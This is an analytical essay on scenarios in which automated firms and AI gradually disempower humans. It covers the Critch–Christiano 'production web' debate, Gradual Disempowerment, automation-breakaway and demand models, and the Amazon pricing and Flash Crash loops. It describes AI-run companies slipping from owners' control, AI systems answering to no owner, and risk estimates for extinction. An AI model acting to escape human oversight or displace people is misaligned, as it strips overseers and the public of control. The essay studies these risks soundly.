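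Critch believed competition could be that fierce. He argued that firms whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to beat firms that spend some of theirs on other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that the acquisitive firms win "very, very slowly". He estimated that if the average saving rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%, that person's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

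The loss is actually smaller. If everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, then

$$\frac{\text{final share}}{\text{initial share}} = G^{\,s/\bar{s}\,-\,1}$$

where $G$ is the factor by which the economy grows, $s$ is the person's saving rate and $\bar{s}$ is the average. With $G = 10{,}000$, $s = 0.95$ and $\bar{s} = 0.99$, the result is 0.69. The person has lost less than a third of the original share and is about 6,900 times richer. The economy would have to grow roughly 28-million-fold for the share to halve, so the corrected figure helps Christiano.

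In the steel-and-robots example, a 10% share for people slowed the loop drastically because most of the steel goes into replacing worn-out robots, so a tenth of the steel is nearly half of the growth. A loop that gave up only 5% of its growth could still give people about 1.1% of its steel, and after fifty periods it would be about three-quarters the size of a loop that gave them nothing. A loop that provides for people falls behind slowly only if what they need is small compared with the surplus.

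Christiano expected that keeping people safe, at today's quality of life or better, would take a tiny part of a much larger economy. A need that takes up a tenth of output today would take up a thousandth if output grew a hundredfold. He knew of arguments that a liveable environment would become very expensive relative to GDP, but found none plausible.

Taxes would work in the same direction. In the example, a tax of about 4% on the 99% savers' income would cancel their advantage over the 95% savers. Christiano said taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers. Some countries might cut taxes to attract the accumulators, as in version 1c, but he thought those countries would gain on the others even more slowly. Wars would redistribute wealth much faster.

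The weak point is the assumed saving rate of 95%. Christiano put the global rate at only 25%. If accumulators reinvest everything and their wealth grows 10,000-fold, the wealth of people who save 25% grows only tenfold, so it falls to a thousandth of its original level relative to the accumulators'. Christiano would answer that people who care about the future can save nearly everything too, because a small part of what they own already buys a rapidly rising standard of living. That is true of people who own assets, but someone who lives on wages and has no shares can't save 95%, and the argument doesn't show how such a person would be protected if wages disappeared.

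### Copying and bargaining

Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when small advantages might decide who ends up in control. Suppose two cultures, A and B, both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency develops inside A. Its fully automated companies make A more productive, and B feels threatened. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, so B allows one of its own to develop. Each step is too small to alarm regulators.

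Christiano asked what made the subculture better at gaining influence in the first place. It can invest nearly all its resources, but everybody else can invest almost as large a share. Critch replied that the subculture spreads by being copied. People with ordinary human values who want more influence often find it easiest to invest in ruthless companies or imitate them. The ruthless companies then have many partners who want the same simple thing. Critch drew on a suggestion by the computer scientist Wei Dai that groups with uniform values might coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. In Critch's version, production departments everywhere easily agree on producing more, while the societies around them fail to agree on something as complicated as protecting human values.

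Christiano conceded that the subculture would have an advantage once copying it had become the best strategy, but he still saw no reason to expect that to happen. He also saw no reason why the firms in the web, which compete with each other, would favour one another. He asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China both have widget industries. An American firm that shared its know-how with Chinese rivals for nothing would do worse than one that charged for it, and competition would weed it out. Charging would also benefit the United States. Monopolies inside the web would likewise charge each other the most profitable price.

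Critch answered that two monopolies might well agree on lower prices if both gained. A textbook example supports him. Suppose a steel monopoly with no costs supplies a robot monopoly, which needs one unit of steel per robot and has no other costs. The number of robots customers buy is 100 minus the price. If each monopoly sets its price alone, steel sells for 50 and robots for 75, customers buy 25 robots, and the two companies earn 1,875 between them. If they bargain well, the steel company supplies steel at cost in return for a share of the profit. Robots then sell for 50, customers buy 50, and joint profit rises to 2,500.

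Fast, skilful negotiators therefore have a reason to seek each other out. But neither company in the example has sacrificed anything for the other, both sets of owners are richer, and the customers pay less. Good bargaining between automated firms would make the web grow faster, which supports Critch's story, but it wouldn't make the web act against its owners' interests. That would require firms that are good at agreeing on prices but bad at agreeing to protect people. Christiano asked for a concrete example of this, and Critch never gave him one.

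Another commenter wondered why the automated chief executives wouldn't fix the problem themselves. If they were clever enough to run the world's companies and loyal to their boards, they could foresee the outcome and negotiate a slowdown. Kosoy similarly thought that people with aligned AI could simply ask it to design more cooperative AI.

### A failure of coordination or of alignment?

Some harm would remain even if every firm were perfectly loyal, as in the example of the ten battery-software companies that all dropped human review. One commenter similarly argued that ordinary companies may raise their share price by poisoning their own shareholders.

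Governments usually deal with this kind of problem by making rules, so much depends on whether people remain the rule-makers. The researcher Carl Shulman thought they would, if AI advisers were honest with the governments they worked for. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding extinction. There are few enough of them to strike a bargain, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. In his view, aligning individual AI systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk, unless AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers first.

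Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology until humans went extinct against their will. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3% chance. These are personal estimates, not based on a model.

Critch and Christiano could imagine nearly the same world, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Christiano thought many customers would be fairly satisfied with systems like those in the story, which appear to do a good job and pass the best audits people can understand. He therefore thought commercial pressure might stop short of what safety requires, and he didn't expect companies to solve alignment on their own. Critch wrote that the web as a whole was misaligned with human culture, though each part was aligned well enough for people to leave it running.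 He blamed the low standard that competition leads people to accept, whereas Christiano put the blame on the systems that only just meet it.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the story requires failures of both coordination and alignment, and would no longer be very plausible if either went much better. Critch agreed. They differed mainly about what the next researcher should work on. Shah and Christiano favoured alignment, while Critch favoured bargaining and cooperation because large technology companies already have good reasons to make their systems do what the companies want.

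That last argument has a gap, since a company needs only enough alignment to sell its product. It also works against the scenario, because the more confident someone is that companies will solve alignment, the harder it is to explain how their shareholders lose everything. The practical question is perhaps how much work it takes to check on an automated company. If one team can do it in two days, a board that skips the check does so by choice, and rules could make every board do it. If checking takes a large share of the effort that training the system took, rules alone won't help much, and researchers would have to build systems that need less checking.

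Like Critch, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat the production web mainly as a systemic risk, in which responsibility is spread over many actors and no single system has to behave badly. Their textbook, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, includes it as one of two worked-out scenarios, alongside AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. They distinguish systemic risks from misalignment, but add that systemic pressures can make misalignment worse by encouraging companies to release AI too early.

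### Owners who don't mind

Critch has revised the scenario twice since the exchange. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, changes the firms' goals. Instead of just maximising production, they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. The paper also adds freight and logistics to the list of industries. Living standards rise in almost every country before anything goes wrong, and the story stops at a choice about how to shut the web down. The best outcome is decades of hardship and possibly famine, and the worst is a war with the companies or extinction.

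The new objectives are more believable, since real executives care about size and status. They also make Christiano's point easier to see, because software that copies executives, including their taste for building empires, isn't necessarily trying to do what shareholders want. Critch and Russell argue that an industry can be hard to stop even though people built it, citing oil and tobacco companies that interfered with their own regulation. But those industries had willing customers and well-paid shareholders throughout, so they illustrate weak regulation, not owners losing their profits.

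In the 2024 revision, the new answer to where the money goes is that some owners don't want it back. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines. Some may not care what happens after they get rich or die, some may dislike humanity, and others may think of AI as humanity's children. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. Critch calls the result "industrial dehumanization", which could happen even if their AI were perfectly obedient. He gives it a 50% chance of causing human extinction, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. In 2021 he gave a probability of at least 10% for a somewhat different event.

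This version doesn't have to explain why firms would disobey, but a minority would have to outgrow everyone else, so the outcome again depends on saving rates. Suppose people who welcome the change own 5% of all wealth and reinvest everything. If everyone else saves 25%, the minority would own half the world's wealth once its wealth had grown about 51-fold. If everyone else saves 95%, the minority's wealth would have to grow by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{25}$ to reach half. These calculations leave out taxes, laws and war, all of which the majority could use to slow the minority down.

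As a remedy, Critch proposes protecting what he calls the human economy, the industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. The machine economy is the industries machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities and freight. He wants the human economy to gain enough from AI over the next few years to stay powerful, because he expects companies that earn their money from people to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason.

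One commenter doubted that the slow route would matter, since technology able to replace every industry could probably kill people faster in some other way, by accident or on purpose. The commenter also didn't see how encouraging these industries would work in practice. Encouraging them also faces an economic difficulty, because a hospital has a commercial interest in keeping patients alive only while the patients, their insurers or a government can pay, and most patients today get their money, directly or indirectly, from work.

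## When markets stop needing people: gradual disempowerment and the automation breakaway model

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that markets across the economy serve people fairly well because people earn and spend, and that replacing human labour would weaken both. A hospital's dependence on patients' wages is a small example of this.

### Why markets serve people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two things that keep an economy tied to what people want. The first is the deliberate choices people make about what to buy and whom to vote for. The second is that firms and governments need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

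Suppose a bus driver earns 40,000 a year. The bus company has to offer pay and hours that drivers will accept, and the government has a reason to keep drivers healthy and educated. The driver spends the money on rent, food and holidays, so landlords, shops and airlines compete for it. If a self-driving bus replaces the driver, the company no longer has to offer terms the driver will accept, and unless the driver finds another income, those other businesses no longer have a reason to compete for the driver's custom.

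Earlier machines also replaced workers, but many of those workers moved to jobs that machines did badly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. The argument depends heavily on this, because if people remained the better or cheaper choice in large areas of work, wages from that work would still support human customers.

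*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people's loss of influence in one part of society spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes governments less likely to step in. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford what they need, even in a very rich economy, because AI-run firms outbid them for resources such as land and energy.

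Relative disempowerment can happen even as households get richer. Suppose households now account for 70 of every 100 units of spending. The economy then grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, while household spending doubles to 140. Households are twice as rich but account for only 14% of spending, so a company looking for revenue will pay more attention to the other 86%.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute through prices. Suppose a household has an income of 50,000 and spends 20,000 of it on housing, food and electricity. Its income doubles to 100,000, but firms building data centres and robot plants bid up the price of land and power until the same necessities cost 120,000, more than the household can afford. Christiano, in his exchange with Critch, found no plausible argument that a liveable environment would become that expensive relative to GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the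 possibility without estimating how likely it is.

### Owners, voters and taxes

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen praised the argument but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected AI to have many human owners who would keep each other in check, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply. He saw no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against people.

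In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't involve collusion. He accepted that nobody had ever steered the economy as a whole, but pointed out that power has always needed human cooperation, so people could stop cooperating with institutions that failed them badly enough and replace them. He argued that an owner who insists on understanding and approving each decision will lose to one who gives an AI a goal and leaves it alone. He also expected some people to set up AI systems that answer to no owner.

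Mowshowitz is right about collusion, but his reply on ownership is less convincing. Most shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing, and they still receive dividends. An owner can let an AI make every decision and keep the profits, provided the AI continues to pay them out. Critch's story about boards that stop meeting their automated chief executives also doesn't explain why owners who give up decisions would lose the profits.

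*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends the point about ownership. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income from their work goes to the owners of capital. They don't need to be clever investors, because AI can invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to only the cost of running them, since firms can quickly make more computing power. If AI wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The essay concludes that economic power would become very concentrated, but among humans.

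This seems to be the strongest published objection. It gives good reason to doubt that people as a whole would end up with nothing, though the essay adds the condition that misaligned AI doesn't sabotage the investments. It is much less reassuring for someone who owns no shares. If a thousand families owned every machine, the economy would still serve human owners, so it wouldn't count as fully decoupled, but everyone else would depend on those families' generosity or on taxes.

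Mowshowitz thinks a tax on AI income is probably a good idea, but he expects trouble collecting it because human income will be hard to tell from AI income when most people work under an AI's direction. He also asks what would keep governments willing to collect it. He doubts that votes alone would be enough, because he believes ordinary people have influence mainly when others need their work and fear their resistance.

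Oil states are perhaps the nearest real-world comparison, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Saudi Arabia's rulers have shared much of the oil money with citizens while giving them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. The comparison is loose, because both countries still need workers for nearly everything except oil. But it suggests that the order of events matters, and that people may more easily keep a share of machine income if they secure their claim to it early.

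### When machines can pay for more machines

Both sides of this dispute assume that firms will keep adding machines, but somebody has to pay for them. Today part of the money comes from workers' savings, so automation could slow itself by cutting wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a paper by Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman dated October 2026, works out when lower wages would no longer slow automation.

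In their model, output comes from capital, human labour and *artificial labour*, which is the capacity of AI to do work that would otherwise need people. Artificial labour does a worker's job, but an owner can buy it, copy it and add to it like any other machine. The *automation frontier*, $\beta$, is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs. It runs from 0 to 1, and output is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left[(1-\beta)\,a^{\theta}L^{\rho} + \beta\,\Lambda^{\rho}\right]^{(1-\alpha)/\rho}$$

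Here $K$ is capital, $L$ is human labour and $\Lambda$ is artificial labour. The term $a^{\theta}$ measures how much AI helps people in the tasks they keep. Capital receives a share $\alpha$ of all income, and $\rho$ sets how easily artificial labour can substitute for human labour.

Each kind of income has its own saving rate. *Automation breakaway* occurs when

$$\sigma^K Y^K + \sigma^\Lambda Y^\Lambda \;\ge\; T$$

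where $Y^K$ and $Y^\Lambda$ are the incomes from capital and artificial labour, and $\sigma^K$ and $\sigma^\Lambda$ are the fractions of them that their owners save. $T$ is the least it costs to maintain the existing machines and AI, and to push the automation frontier forward at a required pace. At breakaway, automation can continue even if workers save nothing.

A hypothetical economy has an income of 100, of which 50 goes to labour, 35 to capital and 15 to artificial labour. Owners save 40% of capital income and 50% of artificial-labour income, and automation requires investment of 25. Non-labour saving is 14 plus 7.5, or 21.5, so workers have to save the remaining 3.5. Then 15 of labour's income moves to artificial labour.

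| | Before | After the shift | After the shift, with income down 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 50 | 35 | 31.5 |
| Capital income | 35 | 35 | 31.5 |
| Artificial-labour income | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Non-labour saving | 21.5 | 29 | 26.1 |
| Required investment | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −3.5 | +4 | +1.1 |

The shift takes the economy past breakaway without any increase in production. In the last column, total income is 10% lower than at the start, but machine income still pays for further automation. It would keep doing so until total income had fallen by about 14%.

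Breakaway can therefore get stronger while output falls, which is one of the paper's main results. In the formula, automating more tasks raises output only if $\Lambda > a^{\theta/\rho}L$, meaning there is enough artificial labour compared with the human labour it replaces. Otherwise, automation spreads a small amount of artificial labour over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Suppose there are 64 units of artificial labour and 100 of human labour, AI gives people no extra help, $\alpha$ is 0.35 and $\rho$ is 0.5. If firms raise the automated share of tasks from 20% to 60% with the same capital, output falls by about 11%, but artificial labour's share of income rises from 11% to 35%. With the saving rates from the table, non-labour saving rises from 19.4 to 28.3 for every 100 of original income.

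But the extra saving must also cover any rise in the cost of pushing the frontier forward, and in the simplest version of the model this cost is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. If the required pace stays the same, the cost is five times as high when 90% of tasks are automated as when half are. An economy could pass breakaway and later fall back, so Edhan and Hellman call breakaway *viable* only if it lasts as the economy changes. They also assume the required pace, so the model doesn't explain why firms would keep to it.

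### Jobs, wages and who owns the machines

Breakaway removes people only from their role as savers. It can happen while people still do many tasks, and an economy that has automated nearly everything may still need workers' savings to automate the rest.

Jobs may also last longer than tasks. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks, which a person keeps until artificial labour can do every one. If every job had ten independent core tasks, people would still fill about 65% of jobs when machines did 90% of tasks. At 99% of tasks, they would fill fewer than 10%. Total labour income can shrink towards nothing while pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises, so good wages for the people still working wouldn't show that the economy still depended on them.

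In the model, adding artificial labour always increases non-labour saving, but it doesn't always hurt workers. If the share of automated tasks stays the same, the effect on wages depends on how easily firms can swap people for AI. When capital earns 35% of income, more artificial labour raises total wages if the *elasticity of substitution* (the percentage change in the mix of AI and human labour when their relative price changes by 1%) is below about 2.9. Above that level, more artificial labour cuts wages as well as bringing breakaway nearer. Investors may also turn away from workers' savings early. If outside money is costly to raise and wages are going to shrink, investors do best to start reducing their reliance on it while it is still worth raising.

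The model assigns saving rates to types of income, regardless of who receives it, so breakaway could happen whoever owns the machines. After the shift in the table, capital and artificial labour together earn 65. If every household held an equal share, people would receive all 65 in addition to their wages, and most of them would benefit from breakaway. The model would produce the same figures if a few families owned everything, or if the owners were companies that owned one another.

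The 50% tax suggested in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* would raise 32.5 if it applied to both kinds of machine income in the same invented example. People would then have 67.5, including their wages. If owners still saved the same fractions of what was left, non-labour saving would fall from 29 to 14.5, which is 10.5 short of the required 25. People could make up the difference by saving about 16% of their income. Automation could then continue on schedule, and people would be its savers and customers again. A 14% tax would be enough to bring the economy back to the edge of breakaway.

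### When nobody is buying

Other economists expect the process to run into trouble because workers are also customers. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) describes a stress test of very rapid AI adoption and defines its central term, *Ghost GDP*, as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages. If output grows by 4% and wages fall by 1%, Ghost GDP is five percentage points. Standard statistics could then look healthy while most people's spending power shrank.

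In Chen's model, firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the lost sales reduce profits. Firms respond by cutting costs with still more AI. New kinds of work for people counteract this cycle, and if they appear fast enough, the labour share holds up. If AI improves somewhat faster than new work appears, the labour share settles at a lower level. Beyond a certain speed of improvement, the cycle reinforces itself and the labour share collapses unless the government intervenes.

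In Chen's simulation, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years if AI capability grows by 20% a year and there is no new policy. By comparison, US consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast, and the result depends on the settings. When Chen varied all the settings together in 2,000 runs, the typical run was benign because displaced workers moved into new work. About 14% of the runs produced a crisis in which demand fell short by more than 30%.

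Owners' spending matters especially in Chen's model, which assumes that owners spend only 15% of their income while workers spend 85%. The paper puts real estimates for owners at 30% to 40%. Suppose the labour share falls from 56% to 36%. With Chen's figure for owners, consumption drops from 54% of output to 40%. If owners spend 35%, it drops from 63% to 53%, still a serious fall but a much smaller one. Lower prices could soften the fall further. Chen acknowledges that AI may make goods cheaper, so that people can buy more with the same wages.

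As evidence, Chen points out that US money now changes hands less often. Each dollar in a broad measure of the money supply supported 2.19 dollars of GDP in 1997 and 1.41 in 2025. This fits the model, but most of that period came before modern AI, and the figure also falls when central banks create money that nobody spends. Chen's formula for this rate counts consumption and government transfers but leaves out what firms spend on machines. That money also changes hands, and a self-sustaining loop would depend on this kind of spending.

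In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of the AI layoff trap, each firm replaces too many workers because its rivals bear most of the lost sales. The basic model leaves out owners' spending, and including it reduces the damage. In the earlier example, each replaced worker saved a firm 70 and cost the industry 35 in sales. If every job were equally easy to automate, sales would not fall as long as owners spent at least half of that 70 on the industry's products.

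In practice some jobs are harder to automate than others, and replacing people in the harder ones saves less money for owners to spend. With ten firms and owners who spend half their profits, the firms would still automate about 1.8 times as many tasks as would be best for them jointly, compared with 1.9 times if owners spent nothing. More productive AI makes this excess worse, because each firm tries to win customers from the others by producing more, but the gains cancel out if they all do it.

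In the model, a tax on profits doesn't change how many workers a firm replaces, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm decides. A universal basic income doesn't change it either, though it does keep people buying. A tax on each automated task would slow automation, and in the example the right amount is 31.5 per task. A basic income could therefore be enough to keep people as customers, but keeping them as workers too would require the tax on automation.

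Neither paper shows automation stopping. In Chen's worst cases, it speeds up as sales fall, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study a single period, so their firms never run out of money for the next round of machines. But both papers describe how profits could fall, and breakaway depends on saving out of profits.

### What decides between breakaway and a stall

Edhan and Hellman's model has no unsold goods. Whatever people and owners save is available to pay for machines, which resembles Tugan-Baranovsky's claim that production creates its own market. In the other two models, spending can fall short of output. The invented economy from the table shows how much the results depend on this difference.

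Suppose workers save 15% of their wages, as in Chen's figures. Before the shift, total saving is 29, and firms invest 29. The shift moves 15 of income from workers to owners who save half of it, so total saving rises to 34.25. If firms order 34.25 of new equipment, total spending stays the same, income stays at 100, and the economy passes breakaway with 29 of non-labour saving.

If firms go on ordering only 29, some goods go unsold, firms cut production, and incomes shrink until people want to save no more than 29. Total income has then fallen to about 84.7 and non-labour saving is 24.6, just short of the 25 that automation requires. The same shift leads to breakaway or misses it depending on whether firms order about 5 more machines' worth of equipment. If falling sales led them to invest less than 25, automation would fall behind its required pace.

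Kalecki's question about why owners would keep investing is therefore as important here as it was for coal and iron. The answer depends partly on what the machines are for. A company that makes toasters has no reason to build another factory when fewer people can afford toasters, but a company that makes mining robots, like the one in Alexander's loop, can keep building as long as mining companies keep ordering them. Edhan and Hellman's model can't separate these cases because it has only one kind of output, which can be either consumed or used as machinery.

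Owners could also keep sales up by consuming more themselves, but that would delay breakaway. If they saved only 30% of both kinds of machine income after the shift, non-labour saving would be 19.5 instead of 29. Automation can finance itself without a slump only if owners prefer investing to consuming and keep investing when human customers disappear.

The speed of automation affects both outcomes. When it is slow, displaced workers have time to find other jobs, and investment has a smaller gap to fill each year. Chen found that the results depended mostly on how fast AI improves and how fast new work appears. Government transfers can give workers more time to adjust. In Chen's rapid-adoption scenario, the labour share falls towards zero without any policy, but stays above 40% if a large transfer programme starts within six months.

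### The long run

If the process doesn't stall, economists have a fairly clear picture of where it leads. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes three economic eras by what was scarce in each. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, and the growing population kept wages near subsistence. In the industrial era it was labour, because firms could add machines much faster than the population grew, and wages rose about twentyfold. In an economy where AI and robots can do any job, Korinek writes output as

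$$Y = A\,F(K,\; L + M)$$

where $A$ is technology, $K$ is ordinary capital, $L$ is human labour and $M$ is the machines that can replace it. Firms can make more of both $K$ and $M$, so the fixed number of workers no longer holds back growth.

A simple version of the formula shows the effect on wages. Let $A$ be 1 and let output be $\sqrt{K(L+M)}$, with 100 units of capital, 100 workers and no machines that can replace them. Output is 100, and workers earn half of it, 50. If firms increase capital alone a hundredfold, output rises only tenfold, to 1,000, and wages rise to 500. But if they also add 9,900 units of machine labour, output rises a hundredfold, to 10,000. The workers still earn 50 in total, as they did at the start, but their share of income has fallen from 50% to 0.5%.

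Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models this limit, in which labour's share of income vanishes. As Edhan and Hellman summarise it, growing computing power lets machines do more and more of the economically valuable work. This would be an extreme form of relative disempowerment, unless people also owned the machines.

Trammell and Korinek (2026) show in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* how enough automation can make machine inputs self-replicating, with machines producing more machines without people. Edhan and Hellman add that an economy could have this ability and fail to use it. Engineering determines whether machines can replicate themselves, but breakaway also depends on what owners do with the income. Suppose machines worth 100 produce output worth 30 a year, while machines worth 10 wear out. The output is more than enough to replace the worn-out machines. If the owners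 put 60% of it back into machines, the stock grows by 8% in the first year. If they put back only 30% and consume the rest, the stock shrinks by 1%.

Land, which limited growth in Korinek's first era, doesn't appear in the formula for the last one. Leaving it out is reasonable if machines use little land or if other inputs can replace it. But if mines, power plants and data centres need a lot of land, it could become scarce again, which would slow growth and raise rents. Landowners would gain, while tenants on unchanged wages would have less left for everything else.

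## Two real loops between programs: an overpriced book and the 2010 Flash Crash

The breakaway models describe economies that don't exist yet, but programs have been setting prices and trading with each other for years, and some of them have formed loops by accident. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs raised the price of a biology book to more than $23 million. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive the US stock market down and back up in about 36 minutes.

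### A book about flies

The biologist Michael Eisen describes the first loop in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on fly genetics. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, each had thousands of customer ratings. Eisen at first thought the price was a joke, but two established businesses were both asking well over a million dollars, and the prices looked random, so he suspected that a computer had set them. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

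He kept watching and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$$

which is a rise of 26.8% a day. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the first price Eisen's lab saw for the dearer copy as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds from there come within about $50 of the peak on 18 April. If the dearer copy had started at $100, the number of rounds to the peak would have been

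$$n = \frac{\ln(23{,}698{,}656/100)}{\ln 1.2684} \approx 52$$

or about seven and a half weeks.

Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book. Because it had better customer ratings, some buyers might pay it more. It could then buy profnath's copy and send that on, and the 27% markup would cover its costs. Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, adds that a bookseller may price high because a more expensive copy looks like a better one.

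The rules did harm only in combination. With profnath charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have pushed prices up. Two sellers who undercut each other drive prices down instead. If each went 1% below the other, a $50 book would cost less than a dollar after 195 rounds. Gregory says most automatically priced books do fall this way, often to a penny plus shipping.

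On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. It isn't clear who intervened. Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices (UPI, 2011), while Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credited profnath. Amazon and the sellers didn't answer CNN's questions. Whoever intervened seems to have changed the price but not the rules, because the price climbed again. Anderson found the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and two days later it was $976.98, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). The head of a pricing software company told CNN that a price ceiling would have prevented the episode. A ceiling of $1,000 would have stopped the climb from $100 after about ten rounds.

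### Thirteen minutes in May

The second loop involved real trades. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Its main findings appeared on 30 September 2010.

The Flash Crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day and paid out in cash rather than shares. According to the joint report quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts at 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across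 the market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

A seller who keeps to a fixed share of trading sells slowly when the market is quiet, so this was a reasonable way to avoid overwhelming it. The exchange, CME, defended the order on similar grounds. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and called the orders legitimate.

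High-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, were among the first buyers. They also followed a sensible rule, which was to resell quickly, because a firm with tiny margins can't afford to hold many contracts when prices drop. But the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and the high-frequency and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 between them. Other buyers had to take the rest, and they were leaving the market.

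The fast traders began passing contracts to one another, which the joint report compares to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

The fund's program based its selling rate on trading volume, so this circulation could make it sell faster even if demand hadn't risen. If the fast traders had kept up that pace for a full minute, their trades alone could have led the program to sell up to 10,400 contracts in the next minute, compared with its average until then of about 2,600 a minute.

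A simple model shows when such a loop would run away. Let $s_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, $V$ the trading that would have happened without it, and $k$ the number of trades that follow from each contract it sells, counting the sale itself. Then

$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V + k\,s_t)$$

If $V$ is 10,000 and every contract goes straight to a lasting owner, $k$ is 1 and sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands ten times, they settle at 9,000. If $k$ is above about eleven, $0.09k$ is greater than one and sales grow every minute until the order runs out. The price of the fly book exploded under the same condition. The real market had many other sellers, so the model only illustrates the mechanism.

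### Five seconds without a trade

At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the E-mini, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange had programmed them to pause whenever a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price more than six index points beyond its last level.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could be filled. The hot-potato trading stopped, and new buyers had time to appear. Trading reopened with an auction that set a single starting price. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in thirteen minutes, then rose 6.4% over the next twenty-three. We can't tell from one event how far the price would have fallen without the pause, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

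The brake covered only the E-mini, however. Shares and funds on the stock exchanges kept falling, partly because small investors had standing orders to sell if prices dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Regulators later extended the brake to individual stocks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

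That didn't end flash crashes. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and others in 2019.

### How much blame the fast traders deserve

Kirilenko and colleagues had access to records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. In the 2014 version of their paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. These traders tended to take the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved, which left slower traders with a worse price. This makes little difference on a calm day, but it speeds up the fall when prices are already dropping.

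The final version, from 2017, is milder. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the fast traders' holdings responded to price changes in the same way throughout. The holdings of a slower group, which they call market makers, responded differently during the crash.

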